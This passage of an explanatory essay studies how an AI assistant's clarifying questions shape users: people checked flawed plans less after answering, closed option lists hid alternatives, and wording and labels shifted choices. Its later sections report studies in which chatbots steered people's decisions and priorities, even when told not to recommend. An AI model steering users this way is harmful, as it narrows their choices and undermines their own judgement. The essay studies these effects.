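The evidence that people who had answered questions noticed fewer mistakes overall is weaker. They named the mistake in 30% of flawed plans, compared with 38% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people also kept a paragraph even though they later said they had noticed its mistake.

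### Why people may check less after a question

A general rise in trust doesn't explain the pattern. If being asked questions made people believe whatever the model proposed next, they should have accepted more mistakes throughout the plan. But in the part the questions didn't cover, they accepted barely more than people who had received no questions. Ratings of trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly either. Trust may still play some part, since most people who answered questions agreed that doing so made them trust the final plan more.

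People caught fewer mistakes on the topics the questions raised, which suggests that the questions did not make them examine those topics more closely. The questions may still have drawn their attention to the right paragraph, where they checked only that it followed their answer. For example, someone who had chosen to fit the lock themselves might confirm that this was in the plan and move on without reading the delivery time.

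Another possibility is that answering a question makes a topic feel settled. Participants who had answered questions reported having fewer requirements and preferences to keep track of, and less need to double-check. But the parts covered by questions may simply have suited them better, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Those parts always followed the participant's choice, while the software picked an option at random for the uncovered part. Someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves would look harder at a paragraph in which a fitter did it, and so might find the mistake.

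Zheng and colleagues think the better fit explains much of why the extra acceptance came in the parts the questions covered, and that people checked the plan as a whole less because they felt that topics were settled. Kramer (2007), in *The Effect of Measurement Task Transparency on Preference Construction*, suggests that people's response to a personalized offer may depend on how easily they recognize the preferences they stated earlier.

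The researchers could also ask people at the end which option they would have chosen for the part that no question covered. In about half the cases, the random paragraph would match their preference by chance. If people accepted mistakes in those paragraphs as often as in the covered parts, the result would be explained by how well the text fit their preferences. If they still accepted fewer, answering a question would have an effect of its own.

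### Whether users are right to check less

Users may be right to check less after answering questions, because a plan based on their answers should need fewer changes. Some of the results support this. After answering questions, participants accepted more of the correct plans, and they asked for a different option as a matter of taste in 11% of cases, compared with 19% without questions.

But acceptance of flawed plans rose nearly as much (13 points, compared with 15). A user who says they will fit the lock themselves has told the model nothing about delivery times, so they have no reason to stop checking the delivery date.

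The researchers kept the number of flawed plans the same in both groups, but in real use, questions might reduce it. Suppose that 20 in every 100 plans break a requirement when the model asks nothing. At the acceptance rates above, users would accept 20 × 0.39 = 7.8 of them unchanged. With questions, they would accept the same number if 15 in every 100 were flawed, since 15 × 0.52 is also 7.8. Questions would therefore have to prevent a quarter of these mistakes to leave users no worse off. If all the mistakes were in parts that a question had covered, questions would have to prevent about a third.

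Nobody seems to have measured whether clarifying questions steer users too. In earlier experiments, questions helped models recover missing details, but that doesn't show that questions make a model better at following requirements the user has already stated. To support the claim that users can safely check less, an experiment would need a model that makes its own mistakes and responds to follow-up requests. If people who answered questions checked less and still ended up with fewer broken requirements, they would be justified in checking less. Higher satisfaction alone wouldn't show this, because participants who answered questions were more satisfied even though both groups received equally many flawed plans.

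Two out of three plans were flawed, presumably far more than users would tolerate in practice, and no participant had to use the lock or live in the apartment. People might check more carefully when they will have to pay for the result. Until someone tests this, a model could take over some of the checking. It has a record of which topics it asked about, so it can recheck those parts of its answer against the user's requirements before showing them, as Zheng and colleagues suggest.

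### What "oak or pine?" leaves out

In the experiment, the researchers chose sensible questions and gave each option an advantage and a drawback. A model's own question may not be sensible, and its options may not come with advantages and drawbacks. The question also limits the choice, since asking "oak or pine?" about a table rules out metal.

With four possible materials (pine, oak, plywood and steel), the table had 1,024 possible designs. Asking "Oak or pine?" removes 512 of them before the user answers, and the answer removes another 256. In the information-gain calculation, uncertainty falls by two bits, but the user supplied only one of them, and the model supplied the other by leaving out plywood and steel. This silent choice is easy to miss because the conversation shows the user choosing the material.

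Survey research suggests that few people name an option they weren't offered, though a user could reply "steel, actually". Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a poll after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. Some were asked an *open* question and answered in their own words. Others were asked a *closed* question, in which they heard five issues but could still name a different one.

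| | Open question | Closed question |
|---|---|---|
| Named the economy | 35% | 58% |
| Named an issue outside the five | 43% | 8% |

The closed question allowed other answers, but far fewer people gave one. So if a list of materials omits metal, only some of the users who would have asked for it may write it in an "Other" box, which Anthropic recommends including for Claude Code. People may also like short lists less. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) found that search engine users were less satisfied with clarifying questions that listed only two answers than with those that listed more, probably because the two answers often didn't include what they wanted.

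Lists can also help people notice something they care about. *Other Problems with Polls* reports a study by Schuman and Presser that asked what children most need to learn to prepare them for life. 61.5% of people chose "to think for themselves" when it was on a list, but only 4.6% came up with it on their own. Presumably many people valued independent thinking but didn't think to mention it. Similarly, *DimSteer* (2026), which describes a writing tool that displays ways a text could vary, argues that a writer may not know they want a warmer message until they see warmth as an option.

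If a model adds steel to its list of options and the user picks steel, the list may have reminded them of a preference or given them a new one. Their answer alone doesn't show which. Either way, the user has at least considered steel, which the question "oak or pine?" would have discouraged.

An open question such as "What should it be made of?" avoids the problem of omitted options, but *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) notes that open questions take more thought and time, and that people may respond incoherently or not at all. A novice might just say "wood". Survey designers sometimes ask an open question in a pilot study and then build a list of options from the most common answers. A model could do something similar within one conversation by asking where the table will go and what it has to withstand, and then listing suitable materials, including metal if appropriate.

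### Wording, order and recommendations

How a question describes each option also affects people's answers. In a 2002 Pew poll, 34% of people said that President Bush should focus on foreign policy and 52% said domestic policy. When the question replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", 52% chose the war on terrorism and 33% chose domestic policy. Users might likewise answer differently if a model offers "solid oak or metal" rather than "wood or brushed steel".

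Earlier questions can also affect later answers. Pew reports that people are much more likely to mention considerations in response to an open question if they have just answered closed questions that raised them. If a model asks about a table's wood and leg shape and then adds "Anything else?", the user may well say more about wood and legs and forget to mention that the table has to extend for guests.

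The order of the options seems to matter less. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, studied clarifying questions in the Bing search engine, which showed up to five answers side by side. They compared cases that differed only in the order of two neighbouring answers. If position had no effect, an answer would attract more clicks in the earlier position about half the time. With two answers, it did so in 56% of cases. With five, the figure ranged from 48% to 54%, depending on which two answers were swapped. Longer answers also tended to attract more clicks. A model can easily deal with the effect of order by shuffling its options.

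A "recommended" mark may have a larger effect, though the closest evidence concerns a different label. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), people made decisions with a chatbot that sometimes presented one option as the existing arrangement. This raised the share who chose one division of a budget from 14% to 51%, and the share who chose one college job from 53% to 70%. It had no detectable effect on a third decision, between options with different levels of risk. People can have good reasons to keep an existing arrangement, such as the trouble of changing it, so these figures may not apply to "oak (recommended)". A "recommended" mark could also be useful advice if there is a reason for it and the model's output includes that reason.

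A model can influence people even without marking an option. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 336 people talked to a chatbot and then decided whether to change US defence spending. Those whose chatbot framed the issue in terms of particular values changed their budgets significantly compared with those who used a neutral one, although some people reinforced their original choice when the values conflicted with their own.

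A model may steer users even when it is told to leave the decision to them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), models were told to help people think through a dilemma without recommending anything, but the conversations still temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. These were open-ended conversations about values, so a single question about a table probably has a much smaller effect.

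Tests with simulated users can easily miss these effects. A program whose stored answer is steel can reply "steel" even if the model offers only oak and pine. A language model playing a user with no stored answer may have the opposite problem and be more suggestible than people are. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that the order of two products significantly affected the choices of 13 out of 17 models when price and rating were the same. Order made a difference of only four percentage points for people, which wasn't statistically significant, though the products they chose between could differ in price and rating.
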